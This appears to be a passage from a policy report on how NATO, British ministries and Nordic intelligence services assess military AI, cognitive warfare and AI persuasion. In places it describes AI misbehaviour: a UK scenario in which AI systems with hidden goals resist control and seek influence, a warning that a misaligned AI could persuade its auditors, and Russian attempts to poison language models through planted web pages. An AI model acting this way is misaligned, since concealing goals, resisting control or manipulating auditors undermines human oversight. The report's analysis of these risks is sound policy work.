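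Participants considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones, and ranked NATO's possible responses by how much each might escalate the conflict. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought it politically unacceptable for NATO to set off a nuclear weapon over its own territory to disable the drones with an electromagnetic pulse. From this and the rest of the research, the Atlantic Council concluded that using AI does not in itself make nuclear use more likely, and that the risk depends on the target, the damage and the number of dead.

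The researchers then described three futures, alongside a baseline.

- In "guarded opportunism", military AI brings no dramatic change in the rules of engagement, and good cyber security and a reliable power supply keep its problems manageable. The main danger is AI-assisted hybrid activity short of war.
- In "brave new world", which they considered less likely but more dangerous, an adversary responds to NATO's AI with nuclear electromagnetic weapons and comes to regard them as a normal part of war.
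- In "minority report", hype drives strategy. Leaders overestimate the near-term benefits of AI, discount its long-term risks and race for advantages that do not exist.

The researchers' best-known finding is that military AI creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind compared to existing cyber risks". An enemy can steal a model, poison its training data, blind its sensors or destroy the data centre, and armed forces have dealt with versions of all four before. The consequences are worse, because commanders who rely on AI to see and decide will struggle to do either when it fails. The researchers considered people the weakest part of the system, since they fall for phishing, have biases and lose skills they hand over to machines.

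This is convincing for attacks from outside, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about loss of control. A cyber vulnerability is a weakness that an intruder can exploit, whereas a model may pursue a goal its developers never intended without any intruder being involved. The researchers came close to this problem when they warned that complex AI systems will have accidents that are hard to tell apart from sabotage. But the dangers in their three futures come from adversaries, escalation and overconfident leaders, not from a system with goals of its own.

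### British reports on long-term trends and risks

The seventh edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, published in 2024, looks ahead to 2055. It describes six drivers of change, 22 trends and five scenarios for the future world order. It draws on consultations with over 10,000 people and more than 60 research papers commissioned or written for it. The team also tried out large language models, with people always checking the results.

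One of the 22 trends is that societies and economies will become increasingly automated and dependent on AI. AGI is not on the list, and the closest trends concern the power of large corporations and the competition for a technological edge. A list of trends is unlikely to include AGI, because a trend is a change that analysts can already observe and AGI would be a break with the past. The ministry intended the publication as evidence for the Strategic Defence Review, which later mentioned AGI in its single sentence about shortening forecasts.

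The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers the whole country, not only defence. In it, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science identify 26 chronic risks, meaning long-term problems that wear down the economy, security or way of life. One is "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence", which is grouped with cyber threats and the dominance of large technology companies. The word "capability" makes the growing power of the models part of the risk, along with what people do with them.

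Calling AI a chronic risk groups it with climate change and an ageing population. Events that need an emergency response, such as a pandemic, belong in a separate National Risk Register. The classification suits job losses or gradually growing dependence on AI, but it works less well for an AI system that does great damage in a week. The government partly addressed this by noting that chronic risks can make emergencies more likely and more severe.

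The study includes instructions for a workshop in which participants choose several risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios that combine them. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design ransomware and firms try to hire more cyber specialists, but a shortage of skilled people leaves many firms exposed. Participants then trace the consequences over twenty years or more and decide what to change now.

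Participants are told to reject nothing as too improbable. But they are also told to avoid very dystopian or utopian thinking, because the future will most likely be a mix of good and bad, as the present is. This is sensible guidance for most of the 26 risks, but anyone who raises human extinction or mass death from AI will sound like someone the facilitator has just been told to guide toward a less extreme view.

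### Five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science was less cautious a year later. Its *AI Scenarios 2030*, developed with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the technology department and outside experts, updates a set of scenarios from 2023. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the team began with "critical uncertainties", factors that are both very important and very hard to predict, and defined two extremes for each. These uncertainties concern AI's capability, safety and adoption, access to it, and geopolitics. The five scenarios range from slow progress to take-off.

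| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Position of the great powers | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("slow burn") | Automates many digital tasks but is worse than people at key cognitive ones | China increasingly competitive with the US | Very little economic gain |
| 2 | Many countries and companies compete at the frontier | China the main supplier outside the US and Europe | Widespread malicious use, with attack generally ahead of defence |
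| 3 | Can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay in the loop | Allies share safety standards | Hard to confirm that countries comply |
| 4 | Can do most of what a remote worker does from 2029, with rapid adoption | Britain more dependent on the US | Many office workers displaced; profits go abroad |
| 5 | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | US in control, China close behind | An arms race, and AI with concealed goals |

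AI can do most of a remote worker's job in the third and fourth scenarios and more than that in the fifth. Three of the five therefore include something close to AGI by 2030, at least on a loose definition. The team chose the scenarios to cover a range of possibilities, so this does not mean that the government puts the chance at 60%. The chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wrote in her foreword that the scenarios "are not predictions".

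The fifth scenario is also a clear official description of active loss of control. In it, AI systems have accidentally acquired hidden goals during training. They resist control and seek influence. They already run critical systems and can work together in ways that could cause severe harm. An arms race between the United States and China has taken priority over safety. The team added in its findings that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene.

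McLean hopes that departments across the government will use the scenarios as a shared baseline. To do so, the Ministry of Defence would need to pay more attention to loss of control, which its leaders did not mention in their letter to staff a month earlier. AISI's involvement in the scenarios may help to explain why they cover this risk.

### Does a distant horizon let planners put off AGI?

Foresight reports are usually defended as a way to widen readers' thinking, because nobody can predict the future. UK Ministry of Defence officials warn that without such work, planners will assume a future that fits their preconceived ideas. When the sixth edition of the ministry's own series came out in 2018, many people believed that economies were too closely linked for major states to risk war. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than four years later. A planner who had prepared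 for several futures in 2018 would have been better off than one who relied on a single confident forecast, even if it was well researched.

NATO's analysts make forecasts. A report from Wilton Park, a British conference centre, describes the scientist's job as giving a best estimate of when each capability will mature. At the 2025 foresight conference of NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT), Lieutenant General Nielsen of the NATO Defense College discussed past successes and failures of foresight. According to ACT, he named the timeline of new technology as one consideration in "predicting the next chapter of warfare". An organisation that publishes dates should later count how many were right, and should treat them as estimates whether or not they turn out well.

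The main objection is that the reports look too far ahead. Armed forces plan twenty or thirty years ahead because a warship ordered now may still be at sea in 2055, but software changes faster than that. If AGI is listed as one of many things that might happen by 2045, no one is responsible for it this year, and the official who reads about it will have changed jobs long before anyone can check the forecast.

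The NATO Science & Technology Organization's 2025 report offers some support for this. The STO urged leaders to make choices now and ended each chapter with suggestions. For AI and quantum technology, it suggested that allies write national quantum strategies, pool their research, invest in education and consider how much data and energy they would need. It made no suggestion about AGI, despite the effects it expected AGI to have. The long horizon may not be the reason, since the STO may have thought AGI unlikely or put its advice in the classified volume.

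The five British scenarios end in 2030, within the working life of most projects a ministry is running today, which makes the question harder to put off. The government also asks departments how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure, according to Global Government Forum. With those answers, planners can start to use a scenario to decide when to act, which they cannot do with a story about 2045. Departments are then supposed to test their existing plans against all five scenarios and see where they fail. The Ministry of Defence does not appear to have published any such test. Its plan to put frontier models on secret networks would be a good place to start, because in the fifth scenario the models already have significant control over critical systems.

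## NATO's cognitive warfare concept and the evidence on AI persuasion

NATO has worked for years on the danger that adversaries will use AI to influence how people think. Its published strategy does not mention AI with hidden goals, which appears in British scenarios. The most serious language in its 2024 AI strategy was about disinformation, and Allied Command Transformation (ACT) has since finished a concept on cognitive warfare. A military concept describes a problem and proposes how forces should deal with it, usually before anyone writes doctrine. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations, which supports part of NATO's concern, but most of the effect had gone when the researchers checked months later.

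### From an early idea to an approved concept

*Cognitive Warfare 2026* (Giordano, 2026) dates NATO's first studies of the subject to 2018. ACT's Innovation Hub took it up in 2020 and suggested that NATO recognise a "Human Domain", a sixth domain of operations alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. One of the hub's early papers, by François du Cluzel, described cognitive warfare as manipulating an enemy's cognition to weaken, influence, delay or even destroy them. France hosted the first NATO scientific meeting on the subject in Bordeaux in June 2021, and the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Cognitive Warfare* (2022) contains the proceedings.

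The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report from the alliance's chief scientist, describes cognition as a dimension that cuts across the five existing domains, and NATO did not adopt it as a sixth.

The official cognitive warfare concept took longer than NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) had planned. The Military Committee, which represents the members' armed forces, had asked for the concept. ACT's *Workshop* (2022) describes three research workshops with 167 participants and a plan to finish by summer 2024. ACT was still working on the concept in July 2024, according to its *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024). The approved version dates from 2025. NATO's doctrine on psychological operations now cites it, and ACT's *CogWar Newsletter* (2026) announced a conference for NATO communicators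 focused on putting it into practice.

The definition also changed between 2024 and 2025. Saccone, an analyst writing for the research group ITSS Verona, quotes ACT's 2024 definition of cognitive warfare as activities that combined cyber, information, psychological and "social engineering" capabilities. In the 2025 version, it is "the fight for cognitive superiority", which both sides wage through coordinated military and non-military activities in peace, crisis and war. The Defence Horizon Journal's *A Primer On The Functional Trinity Of The Information Environment* gives NATO's working definition of cognitive superiority as understanding more and deciding better than an adversary.

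### How it differs from propaganda

*Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains the distinctions. The article is by Tanna Krewson, the ACT specialist who designed the concept, and Peter Clarke, who helped write NATO's doctrine on strategic communications. They imagine a campaign to make enemy soldiers believe that their commanders have abandoned them. In their example, an army bombards the soldiers to make the abandonment feel real, and sends them leaflets, broadcasts and posts.

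- Propaganda is the messages, a way of delivering an idea.
- Psychological operations is the capability that writes the messages and gets them to the chosen audience.
- Information operations is the staff function that decides the effect is worth having and coordinates everything else with it, including the bombardment.
- Strategic communications is the doctrine that governs whether the army should do any of this.
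- Disinformation is false material, which a campaign may not need, because a real grievance often works better.

Cognitive warfare is the contest in which both sides use all of these instruments. Krewson and Clarke compare them to a torpedo, which is an instrument of submarine warfare, not another name for it. An action's main purpose determines whether it is part of cognitive warfare. Destroying a bridge to convince people that their government can't protect them is part of it, but destroying the bridge to stop supplies is not, even if the public loses confidence as a by-product.

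The chief scientist's report also includes "artificial cognition" among the possible targets, so feeding false data to an AI system that advises a commander would count as cognitive warfare.

### What AI is supposed to add

Krewson and the chief scientist argue that technology has made propaganda, an ancient practice, faster, cheaper and more personal. They describe the parts of this process in different places, but put together it would work roughly as follows. An adversary uses AI to produce messages cheaply and to sort people by their fears and loyalties. It delivers the messages through invented people or faked video, perhaps answers those who reply, and over time leaves the public unsure whom to believe.

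Of the documented campaigns, a Chinese one has the most detail on the use of AI. In *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (2025), Krewson summarises a *New York Times* report on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a company with ties to Chinese state security agencies. GoLaxy's system tracked debates in Hong Kong, Taiwan and China, studied social media profiles and generated propaganda tailored to them. Before Taiwan's 2024 elections, it recommended themes that would divide voters and weaken the Democratic Progressive Party. The company claimed that it could follow more than 180,000 accounts on X in Hong Kong and had built profiles of over 2,000 American political figures.

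This is good evidence that a Chinese company has built and used such a system, but weak evidence that the system works, since a company's claims about its own product are partly advertising. The Democratic Progressive Party's candidate won the presidency, but the party lost its majority in the legislature, and nobody can tell from the results how much GoLaxy contributed to either outcome. European intelligence services report further cases, mostly Russian.

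The evidence for the other steps is uneven. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Krewson also raises the future possibility of an adversary who reads people's heart rate and sleep from their smartwatches and sends a message when they are tired or upset. NATO Allied Command Transformation has described a Chinese bracelet that monitors emotional changes, but China developed it to check whether its own soldiers were fit for combat.

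| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper production | Observed | The GoLaxy documents; AI writes a growing share of social media posts |
| Personal targeting | Observed, with unknown effect | GoLaxy's profiles and tailored messages |
| Synthetic identities | Fake accounts and deepfakes observed; AI's added effect unclear | Russian networks of fake accounts were active by 2013, before generative AI |
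| Automated conversation | Reported in use; effect measured in experiments | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Erosion of trust | Intended by adversaries; AI's contribution not shown | Krewson's cases, which have other possible causes |
| Timing by heart rate or stress | Projected | Krewson's scenario |

According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence's foresight report on the next information environment predicts a further shift, from making content to manipulating how systems select and filter it. An adversary would then need to influence the software that chooses what people see, and could leave the writing to others. This is also a projection, and the report does not measure how persuasive AI is.

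The chief scientist's report contains no such measurement either. The STO has started 20 research activities related to cognitive warfare, with over 200 experts from 26 allied and partner countries, but only six of the activities are for public release. NATO may therefore have better data than it has made public. The best public data come from civilian researchers.

### AI against expert persuaders

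Hackenburg and colleagues, mainly at AISI and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned human persuader or AI model, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference from that group, in points on the scale.

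The researchers recruited skilled human opponents from three groups. They held a tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The third group was professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

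| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching didn't make the debaters significantly more persuasive, even though it let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. No individual debater, canvasser or other persuader reliably did better than the AI.

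The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI had no lead over the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims were more persuasive.

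The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost completely unable to notice when a partner was giving them false information. A hostile state could therefore use a persuasive model without having a good case.

The result is hard to reconcile with Krewson's account, in which people mostly react from emotion and instinct and "facts do not prevail on their own". Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on information. But a participant who can't tell true claims from false ones is not a good example of careful reasoning. The experiment suggests that large amounts of plausible detail may be at least as dangerous as emotional videos, which NATO's writers have discussed much more.

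In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity gave about 7 pence more. So the AI could affect what people did, at least when little money was at stake.

### From a paid participant to an election or an army

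In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The fourth experiment's effect on donations was no longer detectable. It is striking that a single chat with an AI had any lasting effect, but 1.9 points is a small change of opinion.

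As a rough calculation, suppose a hostile state held one such conversation with one in a hundred voters before an election. If the effect decayed in the same way, average opinion across the electorate would have moved by about 0.02 points by polling day several months later. If the conversations took place on the eve of the vote, the figure would be about 0.13 points. These are changes in opinion on a policy, not in vote share, since someone can change their mind about a policy and still support the same party.

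Reaching even one voter in a hundred would be difficult. The participants had agreed to talk and were paid for it, whereas most people ignore strangers who want to discuss politics for 15 minutes. Platforms also block some fake accounts, and in a real campaign the other side responds, possibly with its own AI. The calculation could still be too low, because an operation could concentrate on undecided voters in a close contest or talk to the same people every week. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

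Army morale is even further from what the experiments measured. Krewson worries that hostile influence on society will spread into the forces by weakening trust in defence institutions and discouraging recruits. That is plausible over years, but to make a unit stop fighting, an AI would have to reach soldiers whose commanders may restrict their phones, and persuade them against the word of people they know and trust, such as their sergeant. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already trusts.

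The experiments may also miss the effect that NATO fears most, which is people doubting that the truth can be known. After Russian agents poisoned Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Russia offered dozens of contradictory explanations. Krewson and Clarke argue that Russia wanted people to conclude the truth was unknowable, and did not need them to believe any one story. An experiment that measures agreement with a proposal cannot detect that kind of doubt. An AI system that produces dozens of plausible claims in a conversation looks well suited to creating such doubt, but that is a guess.

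Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system could use its persuasive ability on the people who audit it. NATO's concept leaves out this danger. It describes machines that can be an adversary's tool or target, but the adversary is always human.

### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that the concept is vague. ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design* reports that two researchers in Hamburg, Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal, accused ACT in 2024 of "conceptual stretching", because its idea was hard to distinguish from related ones. *Cognitive warfare* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Security*, criticises the approved version for treating the human mind as a weapon, a target and an environment all at once. The article proposes dropping the word "warfare", since war requires violence on both sides, and speaking instead of attempted subversion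 through particular emotions such as fear or hatred. It argues that an official who knows a campaign is trying to spread fear can predict what people may do and prepare for it.

Krewson and Clarke reply that purpose sets the boundary, as with the bridge. The distinction is real, but outsiders often can't tell what a commander's purpose is, and the commander may have two. NATO's definition of cognitive superiority doesn't help to draw the boundary, because better radar also lets an army understand more and decide better than its enemy. The allies have agreed on NATO's concept of cognitive warfare, which gives it a practical advantage over its rivals. A committee of the US Congress has complained that the Pentagon mixes up cognitive warfare with information warfare and influence operations, and a commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends NATO's wording as a better place to start.

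A more serious objection is that if influencing people's thinking counts as warfare, a government could come to treat its citizens' unwelcome opinions as enemy action. Krewson's own article shows how this might happen. She asks what would follow if whole populations rejected national values because adversaries had changed their views, and not "because of genuine disagreement". Somebody would have to decide which disagreement was genuine, and an army is poorly suited to making that judgement.

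Krewson and Clarke agree with that last point. They propose a "Sovereign Shield", under which civilian institutions in each country protect their own public, and an "Alliance Sword", under which NATO directs its efforts only at adversaries. Forces could deceive enemy troops but never their own citizens or the press. These limits are sensible, but they are two experts' proposal and not NATO policy. They would also be hard to maintain online, where a message meant for Russians can reach Latvians within minutes. NATO's position on offence is not entirely clear. The chief scientist's report describes the STO's studies as purely defensive, but its foreword calls for investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct" cognitive warfare.

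The remaining dispute is over how powerful the adversaries are. Krewson credits Russia with helping to stop American air strikes on Syria by spreading doubt after the 2013 chemical attack at Ghouta. But she also mentions the public mistrust left by the Iraq war, which might have been enough on its own. Russia's many stories about the Salisbury poisoning did not prevent almost 30 countries from expelling more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers.

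At an ACT simulation in 2023, most national representatives thought their country needed to address cognitive warfare, but very few felt personally vulnerable to it. Krewson takes this to mean that people underrate the danger to themselves, though the representatives may equally have overrated the danger to others.

Krewson and Clarke acknowledge that the evidence for the effectiveness of influence operations of every kind "is thin". They therefore defend a NATO offensive as a way to make adversaries spend effort policing their own information, rather than as a way to change many minds. This is a fair answer to critics of the offensive, but the thin evidence also weakens the case for alarm about Russia and China, whose operations presumably face the same difficulties. The head of MI5 has likewise cautioned against overrating Russian trolls. AI may make influence operations more effective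 by making each conversation more persuasive and much cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues have given NATO its best evidence that AI could make conversations more persuasive.

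## Adversaries' use of AI in European intelligence services' annual reports

Intelligence services are well placed to find out how hostile states use AI in practice, and several European services publish a threat report every year. The reports that Denmark and Norway issued between December 2025 and February 2026 contain a few paragraphs on AI among many pages on submarines, sabotage, spies and the war in Ukraine. The services describe Russians using AI to make fake videos and clone voices. One service expects AI to play a key role in cyberattacks on Norway during 2026, and another warns that AI could help a state design biological weapons.

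### Who reports on what

Three Norwegian agencies publish reports in the first quarter of each year. The Norwegian Intelligence Service, the foreign intelligence agency, answers to the chief of defence. Its *Focus 2026* (2026) deals mainly with other countries' politics, armed forces and weapons. The domestic agency, the Norwegian Police Security Service (PST), covers espionage, sabotage and terrorism inside Norway in its *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026). The National Security Authority looks at weaknesses in Norway's protection.

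The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025) does not mention AI in its passages on cyberattacks, influence operations or terrorism. This may be because the outlook covers threats from outside the kingdom, while other Danish bodies publish separate assessments of terrorism, espionage and cyber threats. But the outlook describes particular cyberattacks and influence operations in some detail, so the service could have mentioned AI there if it had thought it important.

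The services also express confidence differently. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service uses five terms, each with a range: "highly unlikely" (under 10%), "less likely" (10–40%), "possible" (40–60%), "likely" (60–90%) and "highly likely" (over 90%). It says these are estimates, not calculated probabilities. PST has five similar terms without percentages and applies them only to political violence. The Norwegian Intelligence Service often writes "likely" but gives no scale. The three services' main statements about AI use none of the defined terms. They write that AI "could", "may" or "will" do something, so a reader can't tell whether a given danger has a 20% or an 80% chance of occurring.

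Public reports are also selective. PST promises to be as concrete as it can without revealing classified material, so a case missing from its report may well be classified. It also wants the public to be vigilant and report suspicions, which favours threats that ordinary readers might notice. It describes the three Norwegian reports as a way to give institutions a shared picture, so agreement among the Norwegian agencies is weaker evidence than agreement among services that had not consulted each other. Norway and Denmark are both unusually exposed to Russia in the Arctic, so their priorities are a poor guide to those of a country such as Portugal.

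| Use of AI | Reported as happening | Expected or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | Fake videos, cloned voices, attempts to manipulate language models (Norwegian Intelligence Service) | No separate forecast |
| Cyberattack | AI is strengthening state hackers, but no named case (PST) | Attacks in 2026 in which AI plays a key role (PST) |
| Espionage and recruitment | No case involving AI | Fabricated material to support false identities (PST) |
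| Theft of technology | China acquires Western technology, with AI among its priorities (Danish Defence Intelligence Service) | More of the same |
| Military modernisation | Chinese universities work with the military on AI (Danish Defence Intelligence Service) | AI in drone warfare (Danish Defence Intelligence Service) |
| Terrorism | No case involving AI | Translation, images and videos; chatbots in planning attacks (PST) |
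| Mass-casualty weapons | No case involving AI | New toxic substances and microorganisms (Norwegian Intelligence Service) |

### Influence operations

The firmest evidence concerns Russian propaganda. According to the Norwegian Intelligence Service, Russian actors spread their material through social media and websites that pose as news outlets. AI lets them produce large quantities of text, images, video and sound, which helps the material look credible and reach more people. During European elections, they used fake videos imitating established news organisations and state leaders. They have also cloned the voices of experts and academics.

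Voice cloning may matter more than the volume of material, because an operator whose AI is less persuasive than someone the audience trusts can use it to imitate that person.

The Norwegians also report attempts to feed manipulated information into Western language models so that the models answer in line with Russian interests. They don't explain the method, but it likely relies on the fact that language models learn from text on the web and that many also search it when they answer a question. An operator who plants enough false pages where a model will find them may get the model to repeat the claims to people who would never visit a Russian website. NATO's strategic communications centre had predicted this shift. The Norwegian report suggests that the attempts have begun, but it doesn't claim that any model changed its answers.

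The Norwegian service also doesn't name the models, the elections or the academics, so outsiders can't check its claims. The leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy gave far more detail about one operation. Still, the Norwegian service has access to secret material and no product to sell, and it chose to describe these uses as having happened while writing "could" about others.

The best-documented Danish case did not require AI. In early 2025 somebody circulated a false statement under the name of a Danish member of parliament, to exploit the debate over Greenland and damage relations with the United States. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service judges it "likely" that this was a Russian operation, which on its scale means a probability of 60–90%. The Danish outlook also describes older methods. Russia has gone back to inviting European politicians to conferences, and China cultivates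 foreign politicians through organisations linked to the Communist Party.

None of the three services offers evidence that AI-made propaganda changed an election or moved public opinion. PST's account of a 2025 attack on a Norwegian dam by pro-Russian hackers shows how little technology an operation may need. The attack was unsophisticated and could have done only limited damage, but it got a lot of attention because the hackers publicised it on social media. In discussing ambiguous military incidents, the Norwegian Intelligence Service warns that Western societies' "tendency towards catastrophising" could add to the uncertainty that Russia wants to create. Alarming reports about deepfakes could have the same effect.

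### Cyberattacks

PST makes the strongest claim about AI and cyberattacks. It writes that AI is strengthening state hackers' ability to operate in Norway, that they can use it at every stage of a data breach, and that it reduces the need for human operators. It also sees considerable potential for AI in social engineering, or tricking people into giving access. It expects state attacks on Norwegian organisations in 2026 "in which AI plays a key role".

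PST doesn't mention AI in any of the cases it describes around this passage. In 2025 Russian and Chinese hackers, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon, got into Norwegian networks through weaknesses in routers and similar devices. Others stole sensitive information through previously unknown flaws in email services. North Koreans used forged identity documents to get remote jobs as software developers at Western companies, and their salaries may help to pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. PST may have withheld details of AI use in these cases, or it may have been extrapolating from what the technology can do.

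The claim about human operators is the most plausible part, because labour seems to be a constraint. PST reports that China has greatly increased its capacity by using commercial contractors, some of whom break into systems on their own initiative and then try to sell the access. A state that hires this many outsiders presumably has more targets than its own staff can handle. AI that did part of the work would ease that shortage, and an intelligence service could control it more closely than contractors who also work for themselves.

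Danish evidence suggests that AI would make the least difference to the simplest attacks and to the most capable attackers. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service reports that pro-Russian hackers burst water pipes at a Danish utility in December 2024, temporarily leaving some customers without water. Attacks of this type have so far required neither long preparation nor special skills, because the targets were poorly protected. Russia's own state hackers can already do much worse, such as cutting off electricity or the internet across a large area for hours or days. The service thinks it "less likely" (10–40%) that Russia will do this to Denmark in its current situation. Russia's restraint is therefore a political decision, which better software wouldn't change. AI would matter most for attackers in between, such as hacktivists who want to hit a well-protected power company but don't know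 how.

Press accounts can make AI look more central to these reports than it is. Computer Weekly, a British trade magazine, said the reports of Norway's three agencies described threats from Russia, China, Iran and lesser adversaries "made more formidable by artificial intelligence". This fairly summarises one paragraph by PST, but the Norwegian Intelligence Service doesn't connect AI with cyberattacks anywhere in *Focus 2026*.

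These reports are also old for this subject. The Danes stopped collecting information on 2 December 2025 and Norway's foreign intelligence service finished editing on 23 January 2026, months before Canada's cyber centre issued its warning about Claude Mythos. The intrusion into Canadian government networks that came to light in November 2026 resembles what PST expected, but it happened in another country and may not have been carried out by a state, so it doesn't confirm PST's forecast for Norway.

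### Espionage and recruitment

The services describe many spies, and in the best-documented cases people did the spying. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service describes Jian Guo, a Chinese national who was an aide to a German member of the European Parliament. For more than four years he passed confidential information about the parliament's negotiations to a Chinese intelligence service, and he also spied on Chinese dissidents in Germany. In September 2025 he was sentenced to four years and nine months in prison. Nothing in this account involves AI, which could not easily have held the job that gave Guo access to the parliament.

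PST doesn't mention AI in its section on recruiting human sources either, but it describes methods that AI could clearly improve. Chinese services approach people through LinkedIn or advertise part-time work, and they encourage existing sources to build their own networks. The new recruits often believe they are writing for a think tank or a consultancy. Iranian hackers pose as journalists to approach activists, propose a remote meeting, and keep up a long correspondence until the target downloads malicious software or gives away a password.

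The long correspondence takes a person a lot of time to write, but an AI system could write to many activists at once. Fabricated video could also help the false journalist get through the remote meeting. PST notes in its passage on cyberattacks that AI can create images, video, text and audio to support a false identity, but it doesn't report that Iran has used AI this way.

The Norwegian Intelligence Service documents one use of AI by a foreign security apparatus. It notes in a photo caption that Chinese security authorities use software from Megvii, a company that specialises in facial recognition. The photo accompanies a passage on how Chinese services pursue dissidents and minorities across Europe. The service doesn't claim that Chinese services use the software in Europe, but PST reports that hostile states photograph people at demonstrations to identify critics, a task for which facial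 recognition is well suited.

### Theft of technology and military modernisation

In the Danish outlook, AI is mostly something that China wants. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service lists it with quantum technology and biotechnology as a field in which China is concentrating its efforts, and describes how China gets what it lacks:

- Party bodies, state organisations, universities and companies in China work out which technology they need.
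- They activate people and organisations abroad, including Chinese companies, investors, hackers, associations of Chinese expatriates and intelligence agencies.
- These look for experts to attract, sources to recruit, firms to invest in and computer systems to break into.
- Experts and companies move to China through talent programmes, research agreements and joint ventures, while hackers and intelligence agencies steal the rest.

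Much of this is legal, which makes it hard to stop. The service calls it the greatest threat to Danish research, innovation and technology. It also warns that Chinese law requires a significant share of the country's universities, including leading ones such as Tsinghua, to work with the armed forces. Civilian institutions collaborate with military research units on subjects including AI, so a Danish professor who publishes with a Chinese colleague may be unknowingly helping the Chinese military. The outlook doesn't describe a case in which China stole a particular AI system or model.

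PST notes that Chinese law requires researchers to report any software vulnerability they discover to the authorities within two days, and it calls these vulnerabilities a key tool in Chinese cyber operations. It therefore regards joint Norwegian and Chinese research that uncovers flaws as a possible security risk. PST doesn't link this to AI, but if Chinese researchers use capable models to find flaws in bulk, they would presumably have to report those within two days too, and the state would get them without having to steal them.

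The Danish Defence Intelligence Service says little about military uses of AI. It expects the United States and China to keep competing over technologies with probable military uses, such as AI, and writes that AI could have a role in drone warfare. It also notes that Taiwan makes advanced chips for AI data centres and Western weapons, which is one reason a war over the island would very probably cause a global economic crisis.

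The spread of drones is the largest military change that either foreign intelligence service documents, but it is not in itself evidence about AI. The Danish service estimates that Russia made at least 50,000 short-range drones in 2023 and at least 2 million in 2025. According to the Norwegian Intelligence Service, operators wearing goggles steer the small attack drones, and the long-range ones mostly follow routes programmed before launch. Neither method requires AI. The reported Ukrainian deaths from a fully autonomous Russian drone occurred in July 2026, after both reports were published.

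### Terrorism

PST expects AI to help terrorists mainly with publishing, with Islamist groups using it to translate propaganda and produce images and videos. Only a small proportion of such material is in Norwegian, but PST expects more to appear. This forecast is modest and credible, because AI translates well and a small language has few volunteer translators. Propaganda in their own language could reach Norwegian teenagers, about whom PST is particularly worried.

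PST is more cautious about violence. It writes that AI chatbots "may also be used in attack planning" and gives no example or estimate. It puts the chance that Islamist extremists will attempt an attack in Norway in 2026 at about even, but that figure covers attempts of every kind. PST expects knives, firearms, home-made bombs and vehicles to remain relevant.

According to the Danish Defence Intelligence Service, nearly all recent Islamist attacks in Europe used simple means, above all knives. Islamic State encourages such attacks in its propaganda, partly because they are harder to detect. A chatbot would be little help to someone planning a knife attack. The service also notes that militants in most European countries find it difficult to get firearms or make explosives, and that attacks with these weapons kill more people. If chatbots made bomb-making easier, deaths might rise even if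 the number of attacks did not.

### Biological and chemical weapons

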